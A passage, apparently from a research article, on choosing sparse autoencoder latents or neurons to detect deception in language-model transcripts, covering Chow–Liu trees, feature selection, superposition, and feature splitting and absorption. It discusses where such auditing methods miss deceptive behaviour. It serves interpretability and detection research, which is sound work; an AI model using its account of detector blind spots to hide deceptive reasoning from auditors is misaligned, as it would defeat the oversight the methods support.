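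After comparing 2.1 billion pairs, the auditor could end up with only the top-ranked latent. Distance in the tree wouldn't help extend the list, because if the label is a leaf attached to A, the latents closest to the label are those closest to A.

Friedman and colleagues found a related problem in networks that are not restricted to trees. They learned these networks from 25 data sets by rewarding fit to all the variables and penalising complexity, then used them to predict a label. They compared the results with those of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the variables as independent once the label is known. The networks did significantly better on six data sets and significantly worse on six others. All the data sets on which they did poorly had more than 15 variables. In two of these, which had 35 and 36 variables, the label's Markov blanket contained only five variables.

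They trace this to the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, which has two parts for each example:

log P(y, x) = log P(y | x) + log P(x).

Only the first part concerns the label. As the number of variables grows, the second part dominates, so a network can improve its overall fit while predicting the label badly.

One remedy for a rare label is to weight the transcripts so that deceptive ones count for half the total. C and D then share 0.063 bits with each other, but 0.25 and 0.18 bits with the label, so both become neighbours of the label. Copies of A share 0.98 bits with one another and 0.52 with the label, so the tree still links only one of them directly to the label. But by a standard formula, the weighted sample is only about as informative as 79 equally weighted transcripts, so chance links between latents become much stronger.

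### Searching beyond the neighbours

In *An Efficient Search Strategy for Feature Selection Using Chow-Liu Trees* (2007), Schaffernicht, Stephan and Groß use the tree to guide which variables they test. They give two reasons not to keep only the label's neighbours. A variable that adds information may lie further down a branch, as D does, and an irrelevant variable may attach to the label by chance. The second problem may be small in a large dictionary. If irrelevant latents attach to other variables at random, only one or two will attach to the label, since the average variable in a tree has just under two links.

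Their method works as follows:

1. Build the tree with the label as its root, and make the label's neighbours the first candidates.
2. For each candidate, train a neural network on the variables already chosen plus that candidate.
3. Keep the candidate that reduces the error most, and add the variables below it in the tree to the candidates.
4. Exclude candidates that don't help, but add the variables below them as well.
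5. Repeat until no candidates remain that could extend the search.

They compared this with ordinary forward search, which tests every remaining variable at each step. The error is the average of the two classes' error rates.

| Data set (variables) | Error with all variables | Tree search: error | Variables kept / networks trained | Forward search: error | Variables kept / networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
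| Ionosphere (34) | 20.1% | 18.1% | 6 / 38 | 18.5% | 3 / 130 |
| Spam (57) | 13.8% | 17.3% | 9 / 97 | 17.4% | 8 / 477 |
| German credit (24) | 41.7% | 38.5% | 3 / 24 | 39.1% | 4 / 110 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 13.8% | 9.4% | 8 / 37 | 13.4% | 4 / 140 |

The tree search was about as accurate as forward search on three data sets and more accurate on the fourth, and it trained between a fifth and a third as many networks. The tree is therefore a useful guide for the search, at least with a few dozen variables. It is unclear whether the tree search selects better variables than methods that need less computation. A forerunner of mRMR, which chooses variables from mutual information without training a network for each candidate, had lower error than the tree search on the spam and credit data and higher error on the other two.

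In the examples above, this search would recover both D and T, because it would test D alongside C and T alongside L. It would still miss P and Q, the latents that reveal deception only when read together. If the tree attaches the label to P, the search excludes P because it doesn't reduce the error, then tests Q without it. Schaffernicht and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The search also has to train at least one network per variable unless it stops early. For 65,536 latents at one second per network, that takes 18 hours. Forward search would take about eight days to choose ten latents.

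### Making every unit depend on the label

Another approach is to stop the label from competing for links, as Chow and Liu did by building one tree for each digit. With a tree distribution P₁ for deceptive transcripts and another, P₀, for honest ones, an auditor would score a new transcript by

log [P₁(x) / P₀(x)] + log [P(deceptive) / P(honest)].

A positive score means deception is more likely than not. This method can use P and Q because both trees link them, but with opposite conditional probabilities.

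With 65,536 on/off latents, however, the tree for deception has 131,071 probabilities to estimate from 20 transcripts. A latent unrelated to deception that fires on 1% of transcripts has an 82% chance of firing on none of the 20. If it never fires, its estimated mutual information with every other latent in that tree is zero, so its link is arbitrary.

Friedman and colleagues propose a compromise called tree-augmented naive Bayes. It makes the label a parent of every variable and adds a single tree among the variables. For a variable Xᵢ with another variable X_pa(i) as its second parent, the contribution to the fit is

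I(Xᵢ; X_pa(i), Y) = I(Xᵢ; Y) + I(Xᵢ; X_pa(i) | Y).

The first term on the right is the same for every tree, so we can find the best tree by running the Chow–Liu algorithm with each link weighted by conditional mutual information given the label. P and Q have one bit of conditional mutual information, the most that two on/off latents can have. The tree can still miss patterns that involve three or more units. If the label depends on whether an odd number of variables are on, any two variables may be independent given the label. Friedman and colleagues ran a greedy search for links on data labelled this way, and it added none.

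On Friedman and colleagues' 25 data sets, tree-augmented naive Bayes was more accurate than naive Bayes overall and about as accurate as one tree per class, but it needed smoothing when samples were small. On a medical data set with 148 patients and four classes, its accuracy was 67%, compared with 80% for naive Bayes. They smoothed its probabilities by mixing each one with the variable's overall frequency, weighted as five extra samples, which raised the accuracy to 85%.

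In the deception example, if a latent's second parent fires on 5% of transcripts regardless of deception, it will fire on about one of the 20 deceptive ones. Smoothing would then make the estimate one-sixth data and five-sixths overall frequency, so it would contain very little information about how the two latents behave together during deception.

Tree-augmented naive Bayes also doesn't select anything, because every variable is a child of the label and so belongs to its Markov blanket.

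### Choosing units while building the tree

Kovács, Ország and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Naive Bayes*, use a graph of the same shape but can build it one variable at a time, so a researcher can stop early and keep the variables added so far. Their method starts with the pair of variables that has the most total dependence among its members and the label. It then repeatedly adds the variable X with the largest value of

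I(X; Y) + I(X; Xⱼ | Y),

where Xⱼ can be any variable already in the graph. (Their formula looks different but is equivalent.)

The second term raises the score when variables depend on each other, although Kovács and colleagues describe the method as maximising added information while minimising redundancy. Once A is in the graph, a copy of A scores 0.242 bits and B scores 0.021, so the method would add all nine copies before B. With a rare label, even the starting pair might be two nearly identical latents unrelated to deception.

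They tested two versions on five medical data sets with between 13 and 30 variables. Both versions were more accurate than tree-augmented naive Bayes on three data sets and less accurate on two. For breast tumours, the better version scored 94% and tree-augmented naive Bayes 89%, while for diabetes the scores were 87% and 92%. The gains could come from differences in how the programs estimate probabilities for rare combinations. They are unlikely to come from a better graph, since Friedman and colleagues had already proved that their procedure finds the best-fitting graph of this shape. On the heart-disease data, eight of the 13 variables were enough, but on the breast-tumour data the greedy version did best with 25 of the 30.

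The Selective Bayesian Forest Classifier, from Krakovna's *Building Interpretable Models* (2016), makes selection part of the model. It divides the variables into a signal group, whose members all depend on the label, and a noise group, whose members don't. Each group is a forest of separate trees, so unrelated variables don't need to be linked. The method samples many such arrangements in proportion to their probability given the data, with a penalty on links and signal variables. A variable's relevance is the share of samples in which it falls in the signal group.

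One sampling step moves a whole tree from one group to the other. P and Q depend strongly on each other, so they would usually be in the same tree within the noise group, and the sampler could then move both into the signal group at once. A method that evaluates them separately would have no basis for moving either.

Krakovna tested this on simulated data in which seven relevant variables formed two clusters. The variables in each cluster depended on one another in one class but not in the other, and none was informative alone. The classifier learned from 500 examples.

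| Total variables | Forest classifier | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 58% |

The simulation suits her model, and the comparison left out tree-augmented naive Bayes, which can also represent this kind of dependence. A better test is Madelon, an artificial data set from a 2003 feature-selection competition, with 20 relevant variables and 480 irrelevant ones. The forest classifier ranked all 20 relevant variables at the top. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, ranked 19 of them there.

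Random forests nevertheless predicted the label more accurately on Madelon. Krakovna suggests this is because her method forces the 20 relevant variables, which are highly correlated, into a tree. Memory is another obstacle to using the method on a language model. Memory use grows with the square of the number of variables, so 65,536 latents would need about 43 times as much as her largest data sets, which had 10,000 variables.

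## How superposition makes independent features look dependent

The previous examples treated each unit as a variable with one meaning, such as a latent that fires on negotiations. Under superposition, a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of several features, and other neurons in the layer respond to many of the same ones. Two neurons can therefore depend strongly on each other even when all the features are independent. Screening with a Chow–Liu tree handles this dependence like any other, so it can drop a neuron that an auditor needs to tell the features apart.

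### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features f into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed

x = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If only feature j is on, with value 1, the readout for another feature i is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bᵢ). The dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ is the interference. When it is negative, the ReLU removes it completely, and a slightly negative offset can remove a small positive one. A network without the ReLU has no such filter. It never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the most important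 ones and ignores the rest.

The filter works less well when several features are on at once. In the earlier example of three features spaced evenly around a plane, where the dot product of any two is −½, a feature that is on alone reads 1 and the other two read 0. Two features that are on together read ½ each. If all three are on, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were. When each feature is on 10% of the time, two or more are on together 2.8% of the time. At 1%, this falls to 0.03%. As features become sparser, the harm from interference falls faster than the benefit of representing an extra feature.

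Networks trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions arranged them differently depending on how often the features were zero. On dense data, the network represented only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. When features were zero 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

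*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. Morise's autoencoder suggests that a language model can satisfy both, with 256 active latents at a time, 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 total latents.

### Storing features and computing with them

A layer can hold features that an earlier layer computed, or it can compute new ones. Gurnee and colleagues call these representational and computational superposition, and associate the first with the residual stream and the second with feed-forward neurons. A layer can store many more features than it has dimensions because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

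Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least about √(m log m) neurons, while representing them can take as few as log m. For a million features, ignoring constants, that is about 4,500 neurons to compute them and 20 to represent them. But 4,500 is still far fewer than a million, so a layer can compute many features without giving each one its own neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a layer that computes the logical "and" of many pairs of features this way and leaves the results in superposition too.

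This matters for P and Q, the units that reveal deception only when read together. A later layer might compute the mismatch between them, but if it does so in superposition, there may be no single neuron that ranks high for the mismatch.

How much we can recover from a layer's activations also depends on the method. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Methods that search for a sparse explanation of the activations need a width only linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. With 256 active features, and ignoring constants, the linear map needs about 65,000 dimensions and the sparse search about 1,400. By these estimates, a layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for the sparse search but not for the linear map. Scoring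 neurons one at a time is cruder than either method because it doesn't combine neurons.

### Three independent features in two neurons

Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be independent features, each on 10% of the time with value 1, and let their directions be the three in the plane. The two neurons are then

x₁ = f₁ − (f₂ + f₃)/2, x₂ = f₂ − f₃,

after rescaling x₂, which doesn't affect mutual information.

| Features on | Probability | x₁ | x₂ |
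|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ | 8.1% | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | 8.1% | −½ | 1 |
| f₃ | 8.1% | −½ | −1 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 0.9% | ½ | 1 |
| f₁ and f₃ | 0.9% | ½ | −1 |
| f₂ and f₃ | 0.9% | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

The neurons share 0.680 bits of information even though the features share none. When x₂ is nonzero, x₁ is ½ or −½, and when x₂ is zero, x₁ is a whole number. Knowing x₁ therefore tells us whether x₂ is zero, which it is 82% of the time. If the features varied in strength, the neurons would be even more dependent, because x₁ would be −½ times x₂ whenever only f₂ was on.

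Now let f₂ be the behaviour label, with an entropy of 0.469 bits. Neuron x₂ carries 0.391 bits about it, x₁ carries 0.278, and the two together carry 0.458. The remaining 0.011 bits are lost because all three features can cancel.

A ranking would put x₂ first and x₁ second, which is reasonable. The Chow–Liu algorithm first links the neurons to each other, at 0.680 bits, and then links x₂ to the label. It drops the link between x₁ and the label because that would close a loop. An auditor who keeps only the label's neighbours gets 0.391 bits and loses 0.067. Almost all of the loss comes from cases in which f₂ and f₃ are both on. They cancel in x₂, so the tree gives f₂ a 1.2% chance of being on, although x₁ = −1 shows that f₂ is certainly on.

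If the auditor records x₂ only as on or off, its recorded value is the same for f₂ and f₃, and its score falls from 0.391 to 0.211 bits, below that of x₁. The tree then attaches the label to x₁ and drops x₂. Since x₁ already determines whether x₂ is on, the two neurons together provide only 0.278 bits. On/off scoring suits latents, which are rarely negative, but here the sign of x₂'s activation carries much of the information.

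The Gaussian formula, which uses only correlation, gives a third result. The two neurons are uncorrelated because the contributions of f₂ and f₃ cancel, so the formula gives them zero mutual information. A tree built with it would link the label to both neurons and lose nothing, but only because f₂ and f₃ happen to have the same variance. The formula also gives x₂ a score of 0.5 bits, which is more than the label's entropy.

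If the label is f₁ instead, x₁ carries all 0.458 bits and x₂ carries none, so the tree loses no information. The only difference is that f₁'s direction lines up with a neuron.

In the residual stream, even this alignment is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the activations of a layer without a nonlinearity, and adjusting the weights to match, gives an identical model. Suppose we rotate the three directions by 10 degrees. Each of the seven distinct activation vectors in the table now has its own value on each coordinate, so either coordinate determines the other. Their mutual information rises from 0.680 to 1.396 bits, although neither the features nor the model's behaviour has changed. Each coordinate also carries 0.458 bits about every feature. But the values lie closer together, so noise or coarse bins would remove much of this information.

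### A neuron that only cancels interference

In the main example, the neuron that the tree drops has a decent score of its own. The loss can be much larger when the second neuron is useful only for correcting the first. Let a and b be independent features, with a on 10% of the time and b on 50%, and let

x₁ = a + b, x₂ = b.

The label is a. Two features in two dimensions are not strictly in superposition, but this example isolates the effect of placing a neuron that responds to both features beside one that responds to only one.

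Because b is independent of a, x₂ has no mutual information with the label, and a ranking by mutual information would place it among the irrelevant neurons. Neuron x₁ carries 0.234 bits about the label, half of the label's entropy. When x₁ = 1, either feature could be on alone. Knowing x₂ shows which one it is and supplies the other half. The tree links the label to x₁ and x₁ to x₂, so an auditor who keeps only the label's neighbours drops x₂ and loses 0.234 bits.

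No other tree on these three variables would be right either. The label and x₂ are independent, but they become dependent once x₁ is known. A tree with x₁ in the middle assumes they are independent once x₁ is known. In this example, it implies that x₂ is on 95% of the time when the label is on, while the true figure is 50%. Putting the label or x₂ in the middle also fails, because the two outer variables remain dependent given the middle one. Removing a link would make x₁ independent of a variable it depends on.

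Adding arrows to the tree doesn't help if each variable can have only one parent. Hutter and Zaffalon (2005) note in *Robust Inference of Trees* that all such directed trees with the same links express the same dependences as the undirected tree. The pattern requires x₁ to have two parents, as in the polytrees of Rebane and Pearl. Latent L, which fired on negotiations and on deception, showed the same pattern because of what it detected, whereas here the pattern comes from how the layer stores two unrelated features.

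More careful estimation doesn't help either. Hutter and Zaffalon's method keeps only the links that appear in every tree consistent with the data, which protects against errors from small samples. With enough data it would keep the link between x₁ and x₂, because their dependence is real, but it would be a mistake to read that link as a relationship between features.

Trained networks can produce neurons like x₂. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, and found a recurring arrangement of two neurons. The first neuron received feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and fed the outputs for A and B with weights ½ and 2. An input of 1 in A therefore gave the correct output for A but raised the output for B to 4. The second neuron cancelled this error by strongly inhibiting B's output when A was active. If the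 second neuron responds only to A, and A and B are independent, it has zero mutual information with B, even though the correct output for B depends on it.

### Which of the tree's assumptions fail

Under superposition, the Chow–Liu tree still gives the closest tree-structured distribution to the joint distribution of the neurons and the label, because that result holds whatever the variables mean. But superposition violates several of the assumptions needed to interpret the tree's links as direct relationships.

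A Chow–Liu tree is useful only if each variable means something on its own. Here x₁ and x₂ are each mixtures of features, and the tree doesn't show which features are responsible for a link between them. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar problem with checking whether an input's activations resemble those of known deceptive examples. Unrelated features can have directions with positive dot products, so a high similarity need not indicate deception.

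The claim also assumes that the true graph has no loops. In the main example, each pair among x₁, x₂ and the label remains dependent once the third is known. The conditional mutual information is 0.469 bits for the two neurons, 0.180 for x₂ and the label, and 0.067 for x₁ and the label. The correct graph is therefore a triangle, and any tree must omit one side. In a layer where thousands of neurons each respond to many features, most pairs could share a feature, so the graph could be nearly complete.

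Superposition also creates hidden common causes, because the features make the neurons depend on each other but a recording contains only the neurons. *SGA* (2021) notes that even if the full set of variables forms a tree, the observed ones generally don't. Latent-tree methods address this by adding hidden variables, but they still require the enlarged graph to be a tree. Here f₂ and f₃ both feed into x₁ and x₂, so adding the features gives a graph with the loop f₂–x₁–f₃–x₂–f₂, which is not a tree.

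Researchers who study a model's weights face a related difficulty. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls interference weights a central issue for moving from explaining single examples to describing a model's circuits as a whole.

### What independent noise permits

One might treat interference as measurement noise, with each neuron imperfectly measuring one main feature. Much theory addresses whether a tree structure can still be recovered from such measurements, and some of the results are encouraging.

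*Optimal Rates for Learning Hidden Tree Structures* (Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and Sarwate, 2019) assumes that the true variables form a tree and that the observer sees a noisy reading of each. The readings generally form a complete graph. The Chow–Liu algorithm can still find the hidden tree because it uses only the order of the mutual information scores. If noise flips each binary variable independently with the same probability, all the correlations shrink by the same factor and the order stays the same.

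Unequal noise can change how pairs of variables rank by mutual information. For example, in a chain U–V–W where each variable is on half the time and each link has a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between U and W is 0.64. If noise flips V 20% of the time and leaves the others alone, V's correlations with U and W fall to 0.48. The Chow–Liu algorithm then wrongly links U directly to W. In this chain, the error starts once noise flips V more than 10% of the time.

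Nikolakakis and colleagues measure the difficulty with one number. For each real link, they take the mutual information of its two readings, subtract that of every other pair whose path includes the link, and halve the smallest difference found across all links. If this number is positive, the samples needed grow roughly as one over its square. If it is negative, more data makes the algorithm more likely to return a wrong tree. When the variables are yes-or-no and their error rates are known, rescaling each reading can correct for the errors.

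Katiyar, Shah and Caramanis (2020), in *Robust Estimation of Tree Structured Ising Models*, show that much of the tree is recoverable even when the error rates are unequal and unknown. Their method compares variables in groups of four. In a chain 1–2–3–4, the correlation between two variables is the product of the correlations along the path, so

r₁₃ r₂₄ = r₁₄ r₂₃,

while r₁₂ r₃₄ is larger in size. Each of these products contains every variable once, so independent noise shrinks all three by the same factor. The comparison still shows that 1 and 2 belong on one side and 3 and 4 on the other.

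Some ambiguity remains at the edges of the tree, where a leaf can trade places with its neighbour. This is a problem for screening because a rare label tends to be a leaf. If the label's only neighbour is a noisy unit A, the readings also fit a tree in which A is the leaf and the label is connected to A and to A's other neighbours. An auditor who knew the label's error rate could rule out one of the two trees. *Recoverability Landscape of Tree Structured Markov Random Fields under Symmetric Noise* (Katiyar, Basu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ambiguity can sometimes be resolved without this knowledge when the variables have three or more values.

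The 2021 paper also states that the partial recovery holds for any noise, provided each reading still carries some information about its own variable and is independent of all the other variables once its own is known.

Interference breaks this condition. If we treat x₁ in the main example as a noisy reading of f₁, the noise comes from f₂ and f₃, so x₁ still depends on them once f₁ is known. The same two features also determine x₂, so the errors in the two neurons are related.

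Independent noise can only weaken dependence. By the data processing inequality, two readings with independent noise can't share more information than the variables they measure, so independent features would have independent readings. In the main example, superposition makes the neurons share 0.680 bits even though the features are independent. Guarantees that a method still works when noise weakens the signal don't cover dependence that the measurement itself creates.

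An auditor cannot estimate interference once and subtract it, because interference changes with the arrangement of feature directions. Elhage and colleagues found that this arrangement depends on which features occur together. Their networks tended to store correlated features in perpendicular directions, but placed them side by side when space was short and sometimes merged them into one. Features that rarely occurred together tended to be stored in opposite directions. A link between two neurons can therefore reflect a real association, the way the network arranges its features, or both.

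*Robustifying Algorithms of Learning Latent Trees with Vector Variables* (2021) relaxes the assumptions about noise. It allows arbitrary corruption that need not be independent across variables, but only in a subset of the observations, whereas interference can affect every observation.

Zhang, Abdi and Fekri (2022) study the setting closest to superposition in *Structure Learning in Graphical Models from Indirect Observations*. They observe Y = AX + W, where X holds the p variables of interest, A mixes them into d readings, and W is noise. They multiply the readings by Aᵀ to estimate how the original variables vary together, then fit a sparse graph, which need not be a tree. They prove that this method can recover the correct graph even when d is smaller than p, as long as d is at least of order p^0.8.

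For 65,536 features, that would be about 7,100 readings, ignoring constants, while the layer Morise studied has 4,096 dimensions. The method would also need around 10 million samples. More importantly, it requires the mixing matrix A, and the proof assumes that A is random and the variables are Gaussian. In a language model, the feature directions are unknown and the features are sparse. The result shows that mixing need not destroy the graph, but an auditor would first have to find the directions.

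### When interference does little harm

A feature that is on 10% of the time is on more often than a typical feature in a language model. In the main example, the information the tree loses shrinks quickly as the features become sparser.

| How often each feature is on | Label's entropy (bits) | Lost by the tree (bits) | Share of entropy lost | Shared by the two neurons (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
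| 10% | 0.469 | 0.067 | 14% | 0.680 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.023 | 8% | 0.453 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.0014 | 2% | 0.140 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.00002 | 0.2% | 0.021 |

The loss falls because x₂ misses f₂ only when f₃ is also on, and the two are very rarely on together when features are sparse. An auditor who wants to detect one sparse feature may therefore lose almost no information. But the false link between the neurons grows relative to the label's entropy, from 1.5 times as large at 10% to 1.8 times at 0.1%. Sparsity can therefore justify using the tree to pick units, but not to infer how the features are related.

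Sparsity also helps much less in the second example. If a and b are each on 10% of the time, the tree loses 38% of the label's entropy. It loses 25% at 1%, and 18% at 0.1%. Neuron x₁ responds the same way to a alone and to b alone, so its activation doesn't distinguish them even when only one is on. The loss depends on whether the neuron that the tree keeps can distinguish features that occur one at a time.

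Pooling over a response also makes features less sparse, just as it does latents. A neuron's average over the response combines the averages of every feature in its mixture, including features that never occurred on the same token. The figures in the table therefore apply to pooled activations only if the pooled features are sparse.

The tree handles some ways of sharing neurons well. In one of Elhage and colleagues' networks, with ten features and five neurons, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons when features were on at most 4% of the time. In an idealised version, a neuron fires whenever any of its four features is on, and the label is one of the ten features. If each feature is on 4% of the time, each neuron in the label's pair carries 0.117 bits about the label, while the two share only 0.033 bits with each other. The tree therefore links both directly to the label,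 and together they provide 0.200 of the label's 0.242 bits. Ranking neurons by their mutual information with the label would also put these two first.

Other neurons represent little or nothing besides one feature. Elhage and colleagues found that, in layers with a nonlinearity, whether a feature gets its own neuron depends on how important it is and how often it is on. In a network that computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, every neuron represented a single feature when features were on 30% of the time. At 3%, most neurons still did, but a few each represented many unimportant features. At 0.1%, every neuron represented many features.

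Many of the mixed neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly always indicate the primary feature, while weaker ones could indicate any of several. A high threshold therefore helps detect a behaviour if it is the neuron's primary feature, but hides it if it is a secondary one. Researchers have seen a similar pattern in language models, although Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over.

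If it does carry over, grammar and common topics are more likely than deception to get a dedicated neuron, since deception is presumably much rarer in training text. A rare feature might still get its own neuron if it is important enough to the training objective, but nobody has measured how important deception is to that objective.

The toy network handles interference by reading each feature along its own direction and then applying a ReLU. An auditor who knew the three directions in the main example could do the same. The readout for f₂ would be ReLU(f₂ − (f₁ + f₃)/2), which carries 0.458 bits about f₂, the same to three decimal places as both neurons together. The mutual information between any two of the three readouts would be 0.051 bits, compared with 0.680 between the neurons. Most of that 0.051 bits arises because, when two features are on together, each reads ½. Recording the readouts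 as on or off would reduce it to less than 0.0001 bits. In a real model, the auditor doesn't know these directions, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to learn them from the activations.

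## Whether sparse autoencoder latents restore the assumptions

If each latent stood for exactly one feature, a link between two latents in a Chow–Liu tree would show that the two features tend to occur together, or tend not to. Interference would no longer add false links, but the features might still depend on one another in loops, which no tree can represent.

For sparse autoencoder latents to restore the assumptions, each latent has to fire whenever its feature is present, and no other latent should represent the same feature. A second training run should also produce much the same dictionary, and the latents have to keep the information about the behaviour. Current autoencoders meet each requirement only in part.

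### Feature splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested latents on an easily checked feature, the first letter of a word. They prompted Google's Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words, recorded the residual stream at each word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, for latents that detect the same letters.

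In feature splitting, one feature is divided among several narrower latents. In one dictionary, two latents matched the probe for L, one firing on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by adding latents to a sparse probe one at a time and counting a split when another latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses this test. Splits were more common in autoencoders that keep fewer latents active.

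They don't regard a split like this as a problem, because both latents are easy to identify. Splitting is more serious for a rare behaviour. Suppose the 20 deceptive transcripts are divided among ten latents, each of which fires on two of them and on nothing else. Together the latents identify deception perfectly and provide all 0.081 bits of information about it, but each alone provides only 0.0067 bits.

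That is too little to distinguish from chance. By the earlier calculation, about six unrelated latents would score as high if every latent in the dictionary fired on two transcripts. A permutation test would discard the ten real pieces along with the unrelated latents. Conditional scores help only a little, since the tenth piece adds 0.011 bits even when the other nine are known. More data helps much more. With 4,000 transcripts at the same rates, each piece would fire on four deceptive transcripts, and we would expect about 0.0006 false matches among latents that fire four times.

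A Chow–Liu tree doesn't join the pieces to one another, because rare latents that never fire together share very little mutual information, only about 0.000001 bits for any two of the pieces. An auditor who finds one piece therefore can't follow the tree's links to the rest.

This would do no harm in a tree containing only the ten pieces and the label, because the algorithm would link all ten directly to the label. But a full dictionary contains other latents that can share more information with a piece than the label does. For example, a latent for a narrow topic that fires on ten transcripts, including both transcripts where a piece fires, shares 0.0078 bits with that piece. If links like this have already joined all ten pieces into one cluster, the label attaches to only one of them, and the auditor gets 8% of the available information.

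Methods that group latents by direction could find splits that a tree misses. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions in the dictionary and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. In their model of splitting, all the pieces of a split latent have the same direction. But when a latent splits into ten equal pieces, the activations of each piece have a similarity of only 0.32 to those of the unsplit latent and zero to those of the other pieces.

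### Feature absorption

A latent can also unexpectedly miss some examples of the feature it seems to detect. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the probe identified the word as starting with S and the model could name its first letter. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

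The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction, ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the latent carried the information about the first letter.

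They named this "feature absorption" and found it in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their estimates are conservative, because they counted a case only when the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual sparsity penalties favour absorption. Suppose a general feature contributes 3 units along one direction, and a specific feature that occurs only with it contributes 4 units along a perpendicular one. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation with a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs it with an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. It also uses one latent instead of two, so training favours absorption whether it penalises the size of activations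 or limits the number of active latents.

To remedy this, they add another penalty, computed over a batch of inputs. For pairs of latents with similar directions, it adds up the square root of each latent's summed squared activations, which favours representing a feature with the same latent every time. The penalty discourages absorption only once enough of the general feature has leaked into the specific latent. This condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined. They report that the method reduces splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse.

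Absorption can reverse the dependence that a tree is meant to show. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on four artificial features with perpendicular directions. When the features were independent, it recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that a specific feature, active 5% of the time, occurred only when a more general one, active 25% of the time, was also active. The latent for the general feature then fired only when the specific feature was absent.

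The two features share 0.106 bits of mutual information because the specific one always implies the general one, while the two latents share 0.017 bits because they never fire together. A tree built on the latents would therefore give the link about a sixth of its proper weight, and anyone reading the tree would conclude that the features exclude each other.

If the general feature is also the behaviour label, its latent misses a fifth of the cases and provides 0.541 of the label's 0.811 bits, a loss of one third. The specific latent supplies the rest. A tree over these three variables would link both latents to the label and lose nothing. But a latent for deception might have gaps wherever any of dozens of more specific latents fires, and each of those latents would be as hard to find as a piece of a split feature. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case in which gaps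 like these would matter.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for a different outcome, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. They assume that each specific feature has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is common to the whole family, rᵢ is unique to the feature, and α sets how distinctive it is. Suppose k of these features are on at once and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly at a cost of λk. One latent for v costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The general latent is therefore at least as cheap when

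λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² for two features and approaches α² as the number of features grows. When only one feature is on, the general latent never gives a lower loss. If deception usually occurred alongside other kinds of persuasion and differed from them only slightly, an autoencoder might therefore learn a latent for persuasion and none for deception.

The formula was accurate to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings where Zhang and colleagues compared the two costs directly. Trained autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. Zhang and colleagues compared how closely the dictionary matched general words such as "fruit" and specific ones such as "apple". Differences between word families followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer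 11 on held-out families. They developed this measure after finding that their preregistered one, which scored individual latents, depended too much on family size.

### Latents that change between training runs

Latents also depend on the random seed used in training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on each of ten language models, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run. Between 47% and 66% of latents recurred, depending on the model.

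Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In seven of the ten models, the highest-ranked latents were less stable than average. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

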